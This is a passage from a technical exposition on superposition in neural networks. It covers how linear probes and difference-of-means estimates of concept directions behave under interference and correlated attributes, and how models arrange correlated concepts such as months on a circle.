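The construction needs long vectors. Since b_i · a_i must be close to 1, a_i and b_i can be nearly perpendicular only if the product of their lengths is large. In Proposition 11, Garg and colleagues show that if no vector is longer than γ, the cosine between a_i and b_i is at least (1 − ε)/γ². The construction uses lengths of about 10, which allow a cosine near 0.01. If no vector is longer than 1 and the tolerance ε is 0.01, the cosine is at least 0.99, and the representation directions of two different concepts have a cosine of at most about 0.15. Raising the tolerance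 to 0.1 raises that maximum to about 0.55. The representation directions are therefore guaranteed to be nearly perpendicular only when the vectors are short and the readouts are very accurate.

Long readout vectors also amplify random noise in the activation, by a factor of ten for a vector of length 10. This makes training somewhat less likely to produce the extreme arrangement, but it doesn't rule out milder versions.

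*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses two terms from brain imaging. A *filter* is the direction that makes a concept easiest to read, and a *pattern* is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. A linear probe estimates the filter. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept estimates the pattern, at least if the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. Because the two methods estimate different directions, a small cosine between their results doesn't mean that either is wrong.

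### Low R² and accurate detection

A linear probe can score badly on a concept that is easy to detect. The simplest case is the toy model's opposite (antipodal) pair, h = z_1 − z_2, for which the best linear readout had an R² of 0.5. Suppose each concept independently has value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Then the variance of h is twice that of z_1, and the covariance of h and z_1 equals the variance of z_1. The squared correlation of h and z_1, which is the R² of the best linear estimate p + h/2, is therefore 1/2 for every p.

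This estimate goes wrong even when only one concept is present. If it is the second, the estimate for the first is p − 0.5, although the true value is 0. Replacing h by ReLU(h) removes this error, so only inputs with both concepts are wrong. They occur with probability p², which gives

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 0.95 when p = 0.05 and 0.99 when p = 0.01. Prieto and colleagues use the term *non-linear superposition* for concepts that only a nonlinear decoder can recover to the required accuracy.

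Detecting whether the first concept is present doesn't require the ReLU. The rule "present if h is above 0.5" is wrong only when both concepts are present, which happens once in 10,000 inputs when p = 0.01. The same one-dimensional projection therefore detects the concept with 99.99% accuracy, although it estimates the concept's value with an R² of 0.5.

The low R² is an instance of a general limit. If N concepts are uncorrelated, the average R² of their linear readouts is at most n/N. To see this, we can replace the coordinates of h with n uncorrelated combinations of them, each with variance 1. The R² of the best linear estimate of z_i is then the sum of the squared correlations of z_i with these combinations. Each combination is also a weighted sum of the N uncorrelated concepts, so its squared correlations with them add to 1. The N values of R² therefore add to at most n.

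For concepts of equal variance, this is equivalent to the bound on total squared error from Shi and colleagues, which gave a quarter of the variance for 16,384 concepts in 4,096 dimensions. Neither argument depends on sparsity, so the limit holds even if almost every concept is absent from almost every input.

Thresholds can still detect most of these concepts reliably. When 100 random concepts are active at value 1 and the directions are spread as evenly as possible, the typical interference is 0.135, which is a variance of 0.018. The formula for random features in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the same variance.

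Each concept is present on only 0.6% of inputs, so its variance is 0.006. R² measures error relative to this variance, so interference with three times the variance gives an R² of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. But detection depends on the gap between a reading of 0 and a reading of 1, which is more than seven times the standard deviation of the interference.

If the interference follows a Gaussian distribution, a reading for an absent concept exceeds 0.5 with a probability of about 1.1 in 10,000, which gives roughly two false alarms per input across the 16,284 absent concepts. The same threshold misses one of the 100 active concepts about once in 90 inputs. Because absent concepts far outnumber active ones, a higher threshold makes fewer errors overall. At 0.6, the expected number of false alarms per input falls to about 0.08, while expected misses rise to about 0.16.

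These numbers depend on the far tail of the Gaussian distribution, so small changes in the interference change them a lot. Li and colleagues prove that for random directions, the readings of absent concepts are exactly Gaussian given the length of h. But random directions are spread slightly less evenly, and their interference has a standard deviation of √(k/n) = 0.156. At a threshold of 0.5, this raises the number of false alarms from two to about eleven per input. If concepts with similar directions tend to be active together, the Gaussian calculation doesn't apply.

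The calculation also assumes that every active concept has the value 1. The readout for a concept with a value of 0.5 would fall below a threshold of 0.5 about half the time. Ivanitskiy and colleagues allow only the values 0 and 1 in their theorems because no threshold can separate a very weak concept from interference.

### Correcting a readout step by step

A decoder can reduce interference by subtracting the concepts it has already found. In the triangle with two active concepts, the first reading was 0.5 for each. Subtracting 0.5a_1 + 0.5a_2 from the activation leaves half of it. Reading this remainder adds 0.25 to each estimate, giving 0.75, and the next two steps raise both estimates to 0.875 and then to about 0.94, approaching the correct value of 1. Each step is a linear readout, but choosing which concepts to keep makes the whole procedure nonlinear.

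Vompa built iterative hard thresholding into a sparse autoencoder. A standard encoder first estimates a value for each learned direction and keeps only the largest k. Each extra step then rebuilds the activation with the decoder, measures the remaining error along every learned direction, corrects the values and again keeps the largest k. In synthetic tests with 1,024 known concepts in 128 dimensions, the extra steps recovered the concepts better than a single readout did.

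The results on real models were mixed. Vompa tested the method on CLIP, an image model, and Qwen3-4B, a language model, with 32 active directions per activation. On CLIP, 16 correction steps raised the explained variance from 70% to 76%. Replacing the real activations with the corrected reconstructions increased the model's loss by 0.026, compared with 0.056 without correction. On Qwen3-4B, 4 steps made almost no difference, and 16 steps made the increase in loss worse, from 0.100 to 0.132.

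Matching pursuit, which finds one direction at a time and subtracts it before looking for the next, did better on Qwen3-4B, increasing the loss by only 0.041. Vompa's explanation is that a few very large values dominate activations in language models, and removing these first keeps them from distorting the readings of smaller ones. Because both methods had to learn their directions, the tests on real models measure how well the methods rebuilt the activations, not whether the directions matched the model's concepts.

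## How correlated attributes change the directions we estimate

Researchers estimate concept directions from labeled examples, although guarantees about reading concepts usually assume the directions are known. Concepts rarely vary independently in these examples. French texts may be more formal than English ones, for example, and photographs of old people may mostly show men. Such correlations change the estimated directions even when the network stays the same.

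Researchers mostly use two estimates of a concept's direction. The difference of means is the average activation for examples with the concept minus the average for examples without it. The least-squares probe is the vector whose dot product with the activation, plus a constant, predicts the concept's value with the smallest average squared error.

### The difference of means

Under the additive model, the average activation over a set of examples is the sum of the vectors a_j, each multiplied by the average value of z_j in that set. For a yes/no concept i, the difference of means is therefore

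d_i = Σ_j (mean of z_j when i is present − mean of z_j when i is absent) a_j

In d_i, the coefficient of a_i is 1, and the coefficient of any other a_j is 0 only if concept j has the same average value in both sets. Otherwise d_i also contains part of concept j's direction.

Suppose "is in French" and "is formal" have orthogonal directions of length 1. Each is present in half of the texts, and they agree (both present or both absent) in 80% of them. Then 80% of the French texts are formal, compared with 20% of the others, so

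d_French = a_French + 0.6 a_formal, and d_formal = 0.6 a_French + a_formal.

These vectors have a dot product of 1.2 and each has a squared length of 1.36, so their cosine is 0.88. The two directions therefore appear to be 28 degrees apart when they are actually at a right angle.

For two concepts of this kind with correlation r, the cosine between the estimated directions is 2r/(1 + r²), which is almost twice the correlation when r is small. The effects of weak correlations with many concepts also add up. If 101 concepts have orthogonal directions and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, each estimate d_i is 45 degrees away from the concept's direction a_i, and any two estimates have a cosine of 0.60.

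The contamination doesn't make the two groups of examples harder to separate. In the French example, the distance between the group averages is 1.17, although the French direction has length 1. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) found that simple measures of separation between the two groups predict how well steering will work. In a synthetic experiment with superposition, the same measures correlated with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one. This diagnostic is limited because a second concept that differs between the groups can increase the separation while turning the estimate away from the true direction.

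### Least-squares probes

A probe for "is in French" can ignore formality in the same data, because a_French reads French without interference. More generally, least squares finds an exact readout regardless of correlations if the N directions are linearly independent, there is no noise, and no concept is an exact linear function of the others in the data.

As with "cat" and "happy", an exact probe may differ from the concept's representation direction. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two measurement channels. The first contains a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and the second contains only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal, so the best probe is (1, −1). But the signal's representation direction is (1, 0), so a researcher who took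 the probe's weights as a map of the brain would wrongly place the signal in both channels.

Noise makes probes depend on correlations. If both coordinates in the French example carry random noise with the same variance as the concepts, the best probe for French turns 20 degrees toward formality, because formality is useful evidence about the language when noise obscures the French coordinate.

Once concepts outnumber dimensions, probes depend on correlations even without noise. The least-squares probe is

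b_i = Cov(h)⁻¹ Cov(h, z_i),

where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the activations and Cov(h, z_i) lists each coordinate's covariance with the concept. Both depend on how the concepts vary together. With linearly independent directions this dependence cancels out, but with N > n it generally remains, because the probe has to accept some interference and the best compromise depends on which concepts occur together.

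The three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane are the simplest case. The table shows what happens when all three concepts have equal variance and only the correlation between concepts 1 and 2 changes.

| Correlation of concepts 1 and 2 | Cosine of their difference-of-means vectors | Turn of the probe for concept 1 | Its response to concepts 1, 2 and 3 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.93 | 11° away from a_2 | 0.60, −0.40, −0.20 | 0.80 |
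| 0 | −0.50 | none | 0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 7° toward a_2 | 0.71, −0.29, −0.43 | 0.57 |

The network is the same in all three rows. At a correlation of 0.5, the probe responds less negatively to concept 2, which now often accompanies concept 1, and more negatively to concept 3. The difference of means changes much more. The cosine between its directions for concepts 1 and 2 rises from −0.5, the true value, to 0.5, so two directions that are 120° apart appear to be 60° apart.

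Accuracy hardly helps in choosing between the probes. On data with a correlation of 0.5, the probe trained on uncorrelated data has an R² of 0.56, compared with 0.57 for the best probe. The best readout for concept 1 depends on the data as well as the network, so neither probe is the network's "true" readout. The cosine between two probes trained on different datasets therefore partly reflects differences between the datasets.

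Haufe and colleagues also show how to convert readout directions back into representation directions. For a single least-squares probe, the conversion multiplies b_i by Cov(h), which gives Cov(h, z_i). This has the same direction as the difference of means, so the contamination from correlated concepts returns. Converting all the probes together corrects for correlations between the concepts, but the theorem requires no more concepts than dimensions.

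The difference of means can still be the better choice for finding a representation direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added artificial features such as timestamps to images and measured the true direction from the resulting change in activation. On three datasets, and in all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, the difference of means matched the true direction better than the weights of a linear classifier did. The linear classifier's weights detected the feature better. They left correlated concepts to future work.

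### Entangled concept activation vectors

Researchers who study image models usually call an estimated concept direction a concept activation vector. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) define such a vector as entangled with a second concept if its dot product with the model's activations is also higher for inputs with the second concept than for inputs without it. For example, the dot product for the "striped" vector might also be higher for red inputs than for inputs that aren't red.

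Nicolson and colleagues tested the effect of correlated attributes with generated images of colored, textured shapes. In the first version of the dataset, all combinations of color, shape and texture were equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The cosine between the vectors for red and triangle showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, it was almost as high as the cosine between two estimates of the same concept. They trained a separate model on each version, so the correlation may have changed the networks as well as the estimates.

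The entanglement also produced a wrong explanation of a model's behavior. TCAV, a common test of whether a model uses a concept, measures the share of a class's images for which a small step along the concept's vector raises the class score. For the class "striped triangles", stripes and triangle correctly scored high in the first version of the dataset. In the second version, red also scored high. But that model correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that it relied on red. A step along the red vector also moves the activation toward "triangle". Because TCAV counts only whether the class score rises, not by how much, even a small triangle component could produce a high TCAV score.

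Vectors for different colors often had negative cosines. Nicolson and colleagues infer that the model places colors in opposing directions because they exclude one another. The estimation method could produce the same result by itself. Suppose every image has exactly one of three equally common colors, and the three color directions are orthogonal and of equal length. Then

d_red = a_red − 0.5 a_blue − 0.5 a_green,

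and any two of these vectors have a cosine of −0.5. The shortest least-squares probes have the same cosine.

The direction we estimate for a concept depends as much on the examples without the concept as on those with it. Nicolson and colleagues estimated vectors for medical concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, in a model for detecting melanoma. When the negative examples were random images, the vectors classified only 50–65% of images correctly. Using images in which a doctor had marked the structures as absent raised this to 60–75%, but the vectors for concepts with opposite meanings were then often most similar to each other. They suspect the shared negative examples caused this, since both vectors now also contain the difference between having vascular structures and not having them. They concluded that they could not interpret either set of vectors.

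Entanglement also affects steering. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labeled attributes. Adding the difference-of-means vector for "wearing necktie" to an image generator's activations gave the people in the images neckties, but also mustaches and eyeglasses.

Similar side effects occur in language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which steering toward positive sentiment made a model refuse fewer harmful requests, and attributes such effects to non-orthogonal feature directions. But the same effect could occur with orthogonal directions if the positive and negative examples used to estimate the steering vector also differed in something related to refusal. We can't tell which explanation is right from the side effect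 alone.

In some cases, correlated attributes in the data clearly affected the estimated direction. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. It derived a steering vector for better reasoning from the difference between correct and incorrect answers to contradiction items. But almost all the correct answers were the word "contradiction" and almost all the incorrect ones were "entailment", so the vector mainly captured a preference for one answer. Using the first principal component of the activations instead of the difference of means didn't help, and accuracy on entailment items fell to 44.2%. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found that a difference-of-means vector for "unsafe" contained directions for rejecting requests, and that removing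 them changed the model's behavior in a targeted way.

These problems are easy to miss because researchers name the vector after the concept they were looking for. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that this encourages confirmation bias, since users may assume that a probe captures the concept they trained it to detect.

### Removing a correlated concept

Researchers also use estimated directions to remove concepts, for example so that a classifier can't use a person's gender. One method, iterative null-space projection, trains a probe for the concept, removes the probe's direction from all activations, and repeats until new probes can't detect the concept. If a probe also responds to a correlated concept, the method removes part of that concept too.

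*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this can happen even when a probe could reach perfect accuracy using only the concept's own coordinates. The cause is again that standard training favors the widest margin. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents profession and the second represents gender. Two typical people are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two less typical people are at (−1, 3) and (1, −3). A probe that uses only the second coordinate classifies the gender of all four correctly, and its margin, the distance from its boundary to the nearest person, is 1. A probe along (1, 1) also classifies all four correctly, but its margin is 1.41, so training produces this probe instead.

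Removing the direction (1, 1) destroys some of the information about profession without fully removing gender. Both typical people move to (0, 0), where no classifier can tell their professions apart. The other two move to (−2, 2) and (2, −2), where their genders are still easy to read.

Kumar and colleagues then tested the method on classifiers that didn't use the unwanted concept, because each had been trained only on examples with a single value of that concept. Removing the concept should have left their accuracy unchanged. On a synthetic task, accuracy eventually fell to the 50% expected from guessing, and it fell faster when the concept and the task were more strongly correlated. On a task of detecting contradictions, where the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words, accuracy also fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. On two sets of tweets, with gender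 and race as the unwanted concepts, it fell below 60%.

Stopping concept removal early can make a classifier rely more on the unwanted concept. In Kumar and colleagues' synthetic task, that concept was sentence length. When the task and length labels agreed on 80% of examples and they stopped removal at the first drop in accuracy, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before removal.

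These results also undermine amnesic probing, in which researchers infer that a model uses a concept if removing it lowers the model's performance. Here, removing the concept lowered the classifiers' accuracy even though they had never used it.

Removing the right direction can leave the concept predictable. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a toy vocabulary in which "go" occurs only in the singular and "walk" only in the plural. One axis encodes grammatical number and the other encodes the verb. Erasing the number axis leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb still predicts it. A probe that still works after removal therefore doesn't show that the removal failed.

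They evaluate the removal on artificial activations that combine the grammatical number component of one text with the remaining component of another, independently chosen text. By this measure, a single direction held much of the information about verb number in English, and changing it controlled the number of the generated verb in two language models. The same approach didn't work for grammatical gender in French.

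Superposition also causes damage, even when the concepts are uncorrelated. In the 120-degree arrangement, removing the direction a_1 leaves the directions of concepts 2 and 3 exactly opposite each other, so they cancel when both concepts are present.

### Balanced data

The most direct remedy is to choose or weight the examples so that every other concept is equally common with and without concept i. The unwanted coefficients in the formula for d_i are then 0, so the difference of means equals a_i. This works even if concepts outnumber dimensions, and it doesn't require every combination of concepts to be equally common, because the formula involves only one other concept at a time.

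Balancing the data means discarding some of it. In the French example, the four combinations make up 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% of the texts, so making them equal leaves only 40% of the texts. If two concepts always occur together, as red and triangle did in the third set of images, balancing is impossible.

Researchers can also only balance attributes that someone has thought of. In the melanoma model, the vector for dark image borders depended mostly on the top of the image. Nicolson and colleagues made the vector more accurate by flipping images at random to balance the position of the borders. It still depended more on some sides than others, and they attribute this to the model itself.

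For probes, balancing the data removes the effect of the correlations but not the interference. In the 120-degree arrangement, the probe trained on balanced data still has a response of −0.33 to each of the other two concepts.

### Covariance adjustment

Instead of changing the data, researchers can correct for the correlations afterward. If they have labels for every concept, they can predict the activation from all the labels at once by linear regression. In the French example, this amounts to computing

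(d_French − 0.6 d_formal)/0.64 = a_French.

The regression predicts activations from concepts, not the other way round, so it recovers the representation directions for any number of concepts, even when N > n, provided that the labels are not perfectly correlated and there are enough examples. Stronger correlations require more examples because they increase the variance of the estimates. With two concepts, a correlation of 0.6 multiplies the variance by 1.56, and a correlation of 0.95 by about 10.

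The harder requirement is having labels for every concept, because an unlabeled concept can bias the estimates if it is correlated with the labeled ones. If a layer of LLaMA-2 with 4,096 dimensions represents more concepts than dimensions, a complete regression would need more than 4,096 sets of labels.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests a correction that doesn't need labels for the unwanted attribute. The correction chooses a subspace based on how activations vary within and between labeled concepts, then projects the steering vector onto it. The test covered ten concepts in a language model, with about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. A steering vector based only on averages had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 on balanced data to 0.306. The corrected vector had a cosine of 0.071 and scored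 0.543. Removing the topic direction using topic labels gave a score of 0.583.

This shows that a correction can work for one strong unwanted attribute that many examples share. It is weaker evidence that a correction can work for the many small correlations that superposition would involve. Removing all overlap with a topic also removes any overlap that is part of the concept's true direction.

The same objection applies to forcing estimated directions to be orthogonal. Erogullari and colleagues add a penalty for overlap between the vectors. In their necktie experiment, this produced neckties with much less effect on mustaches and eyeglasses. They also trained a classifier for blonde hair on images in which 40% of blonde people and 0.5% of the others had a timestamp. An unrelated white box appeared in half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the ordinary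 timestamp vector sharply lowered accuracy on images without timestamps, while removing the orthogonal version worked well on images with and without them.

The difference-of-means formula implies that the ordinary timestamp vector contains 0.4 of the box direction. If blonde people made up half of the images, it would also contain 0.61 of the blonde-hair direction, which the classifier had to detect. The penalty can remove this contamination if the true directions are orthogonal, and Erogullari and colleagues explicitly assume many more dimensions than concepts. If the true directions are 120 degrees apart, forcing two of them to a right angle introduces an error even if both estimates were correct. Right angles produced by the penalty are also not evidence about the network's geometry.

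### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair consists of two inputs that differ in only one concept, such as the same photograph with and without a timestamp. Under the additive model, every other term cancels when we subtract one activation from the other, leaving only a_i. The result doesn't depend on the correlations in the data or on the number of concepts, and we don't need labels for the other concepts.

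Changing only one concept is easy when adding a timestamp but hard when making a person look older. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) uses a language model to write pairs of prompts for this purpose. It instructs the model to write balanced pairs, because if the examples of old people are mostly men, the direction for age also changes gender. The balance then depends on the language model, whose pairs may contain correlations of their own. Kumar and colleagues add that the pairs must be diverse enough to cover every aspect of the concept.

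Pairs don't remove the interference in linear readouts either. But pairs for every concept would provide the representation directions needed for the sparse search that Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested.

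## How models arrange concepts that occur together

Correlations in the training data can change both the directions that represent concepts and a researcher's estimates of those directions. Training often gives overlapping directions to concepts that occur together, because the overlap helps the network read them.

### Interference that helps

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, interference is noise that the ReLU has to remove. Prieto and colleagues show that interference can carry useful information when concepts are correlated, and they call this constructive interference.

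Suppose "December" and "Christmas" share a single dimension, and the vector 0.71 is used to both represent and read out each concept. The activation is 0.71(z_1 + z_2), so both readings equal 0.5z_1 + 0.5z_2. If a text contains both concepts, each reading is correctly 1, with half of it coming from the other concept. If it contains neither, both readings are correctly 0, but if it contains only one, both are 0.5. If the concepts are equally common and have a correlation of r, each reading has an R² of (1 + r)/2. Without any ReLU, R² is therefore 0.5 for uncorrelated concepts and 0.95 for a correlation of 0.9.

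With a tolerance of 0.05, the concepts "Christmas" and "December" meet the definition of superposition at that correlation. Yet a text with only "Christmas" produces the same activation as a text with only "December".

Larger groups can share dimensions and still have distinct directions. Suppose each text has a time of year, given by an angle t, and the value of month i is cos(θ_i − t), where the months' angles θ_i are 30 degrees apart. The value is positive for months that the text mentions more than average and negative for the others. A plane is enough for all twelve months if the vector for month i points at the angle θ_i and has a squared length of 1/6. The reading for month i is then

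(1/6) Σ_j cos(θ_i − θ_j) z_j = z_i

because the sum equals 6 cos(θ_i − t). The month's own value supplies one sixth of the reading, and interference from the other eleven months supplies the rest.

### Principal components and the cost in weights

The plane is enough because all twelve values depend on two numbers, cos t and sin t, so their covariance matrix has rank 2. The same reasoning applies to any set of concepts whose covariance matrix has low rank.

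Let z be the list of N concept values, measured from their averages. An autoencoder without a ReLU turns z into Pz, where P is the N × N table of overlaps a_i · a_j. Each vector a_i has only n coordinates, so the outputs lie in an n-dimensional subspace. The closest point to z in a subspace is its orthogonal projection, so the best P is an orthogonal projection. Its average squared error is the variance of z outside the subspace. This error is smallest when the subspace contains the n directions in which z varies most, called the top principal components.

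If the covariance has rank n or less, no variance lies outside the subspace and every reading is exact. The concept itself then contributes |a_i|² z_i to its reading, and interference contributes (1 − |a_i|²) z_i. The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, so some error remains. A ReLU with a negative constant can remove part of it.

The earlier limit on linear readouts extends to correlated concepts. For N concepts of variance 1 in a layer with n dimensions, the best average R² a linear readout can achieve is the share of the concepts' total variance in their top n principal components. That share is n/N when the concepts are uncorrelated, and correlations raise it. A layer can therefore make more concepts linearly readable if they are correlated.

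Constructive interference also needs much smaller weights. The squared lengths of the vectors a_i add up to the trace of P. A projection onto n dimensions has n eigenvalues of 1 and N − n of 0, so its trace is n. If the network filters interference with a ReLU instead, each vector needs a squared length of about 1 to give an output of 1 when its concept occurs alone, so the squared lengths for N concepts add up to about N. For 10,000 concepts in 200 dimensions, the total is 200 with constructive interference and about 10,000 with ReLU filtering.

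Many networks are trained with weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights and so favors the solution with smaller weights. The two mechanisms can also work together, and Prieto and colleagues do not have a complete theory of when each one dominates.

### Twelve concepts on a circle

Prieto and colleagues first tested the idea on synthetic data with twelve concepts, one for each month. For each sample, they picked a time of year and made months closer to it more likely to be present. They then trained autoencoders with 2 to 12 dimensions, with and without a ReLU.

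With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the months in a circle, as the linear network did. From six to ten dimensions, it placed them in opposite pairs. Six dimensions are just enough for six such pairs. With twelve dimensions, the vectors were close to orthogonal and no longer formed a circle.

The months had the same correlations at every width, but neighboring months were about 30 degrees apart in two dimensions and at a right angle in twelve. The angle between two concepts therefore can't directly measure how related they are.

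Correlations also make the arrangement more repeatable from one training run to the next. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the pairwise cosines of class directions across ten training runs. For six classes in two dimensions, the cosines from different runs had an average correlation of 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.92 when correlations linked all the classes. So when concepts are uncorrelated, the angle between any two of them depends largely on the training run.

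### Bag-of-words autoencoders

Real text has much richer correlations, but nobody has a list of the true concepts in a language model. Prieto and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each word as a concept, which they call bag-of-words superposition. They split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into blocks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each block becomes a list of ones and zeros that records which of 10,000 frequent words occur in it. An autoencoder of the same kind as in the toy model is trained to compress and rebuild about 1.6 million of these lists.

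With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed distinct clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. This agrees with the calculation showing that weight decay favors shared directions even when the layer has more dimensions.

Words with an R² below 0.3 also formed clusters. In the 200-dimensional network, words for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups within a larger science cluster, although the network only partly recovered many of them. So even if a concept's direction lies near those of related concepts, that doesn't show that the layer represents the concept accurately.

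The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle without a network, by computing the principal components of the twelve month columns in the data. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two months were orthogonal. As the width increased, the months became nearly orthogonal sooner than the Roman numerals from one to ten, so a single layer can arrange one group in a circle and another at nearly right angles.

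Prieto and colleagues measured how much a word's reading depends on context by comparing its reading in real texts with its reading when it is the only active word. "Christmas" alone gave a reading of about 0.2 instead of the correct 1. Words such as "December" and "day" supplied much of the rest, and the other words improved the reading in 81% of the validation texts that contained "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly canceled. The reading for "Beatles" depended on context even more, with an R² above 0.5 on ordinary text and close to 0 when it was the only active word.

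A context that strongly suggests "Christmas" could also produce a false positive in a text that never mentions it. The network avoids this with a negative constant and the ReLU, which also lower the reading for "Christmas" in unusual contexts.

Most words still needed the ReLU. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder reached an R² of 0.5 for only the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder to reach it. Linear decoding worked better with longer blocks of text because the data then had fewer important principal components, even though more words were active at once. The usual argument for superposition requires that few concepts are active together, but constructive interference can work with many if they follow a common pattern.

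Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer. They trained it to report which words had appeared so far, a task close to the autoencoder's, so the result is only weak evidence about models that predict the next word.

### Shapes that come from values

Circles and maps can also appear when no concepts occur together more often than chance. Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of code:

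- *Presence coding.* A linear classifier can tell whether a property is present, such as a token being the word "cat".
- *Value coding.* A linear probe can recover a number, such as a city's latitude or the cosine of an angle.

If a network encodes each city's two coordinates as values, plotting its representations of the cities produces a map, whether or not the layer is crowded. To show this, Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add whole numbers modulo 113 and another to give the compass direction between two of the 1,000 largest US cities. Each pair of inputs appeared only once, so no two numbers or cities were correlated. The first network still learned circles, and the second learned a map from which a linear probe predicted the locations of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98.

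The networks also used these values. When Prieto and colleagues kept only the value directions and removed over 90% of the dimensions, accuracy was still 93% for cities and 94% for addition. When they removed the value directions instead, accuracy fell to 22% for cities and 3% for addition.

One proposed test for telling the two cases apart is to check whether a shape matches how the concepts occur together. This works for the cities but is less useful for months in a language model. Neighboring months occur together in text, which could explain a circle, but a model that used the calendar for a calculation could also arrange them that way.

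### Circles from word statistics

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the month circle from the single assumption that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends only on the time between them. Moving every month forward by one then leaves the table of co-occurrences unchanged. The eigenvectors of a table with this symmetry are waves. Each wave comes as a sine and a cosine of equal strength. The slowest pair places the months on a circle, and faster waves add ripples to it.

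Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked the assumption on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The average co-occurrence for each interval between months explained 87% of the variation between individual pairs. The main axes of the months' word vectors matched the predicted circles with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 for shuffled months.

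These circles can form even when dimensions aren't scarce. Word-embedding methods such as word2vec train vectors so that their dot products reflect how often words occur together, and the derivation allows as many dimensions as the table of co-occurrences needs. In the autoencoders, by contrast, extra dimensions removed the circle because the models were trained to rebuild each word separately. Shi and colleagues therefore advise interpreting any shape together with the training objective and the distribution of the concepts.

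When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from a table of co-occurrences for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in 1,000-dimensional word vectors. Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information, because each occurs more often with some months than with others. Two words that appear with the same other words, as words with similar meanings often do, can therefore have similar directions even if they never appear in the same text.

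The mathematics covers word embeddings, but the predicted shapes also appear in large language models. Karkada and colleagues found that the predictions matched well for months, historical years and US states. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to stars and other celestial objects, where it predicts spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. They found these patterns in the activations of five of the seven language models they examined. These matches support the idea that word statistics shape the directions, but they don't show what the models use the shapes for.

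### Days and months in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, argue that some circles are single concepts with more than one dimension. They call a multi-dimensional concept reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that meet either of these conditions:

- The parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
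- The parts are never active together, as with breeds of dog that each have their own axis.

A concept is irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it in this way. A circle of weekdays nearly meets this definition, because its two coordinates depend on each other and are rarely both near zero.

Engels and colleagues then revise the superposition hypothesis. In their version, an activation is a sum of many irreducible concepts, each in its own small subspace, and only a few are active at once. The subspaces are nearly orthogonal, meaning no direction in one has a large dot product with any direction in another. Directions within the same subspace can be at any angle to each other.

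To find such concepts, they grouped the directions of sparse autoencoders by cosine similarity and looked at the part of the activation that each group reconstructs. They found circles for weekdays, months and years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. The three GPT-2 groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility. Few other groups had a shape they could interpret, so it's unclear how common such concepts are.

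The strongest evidence comes from an intervention by Engels and colleagues on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They asked the models questions such as what day is two days from Monday, replaced the activation's position on the circle with that of another day, and set everything else in the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer did. The circle therefore carries the information about the starting day that the models use.

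Prieto and colleagues point out that a circular arrangement alone doesn't refute the idea of one direction per concept. Their autoencoder had a separate yes/no concept for each month, and compression arranged the twelve directions in a circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday, which they offer as evidence that the circle of days represents continuous time. But a mixture of separate directions for Sunday and Monday would lie there too.

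The circle also doesn't necessarily show how the model calculates. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which correctly answers 82% of questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around the circle. The same 28 neurons in layer 18 do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

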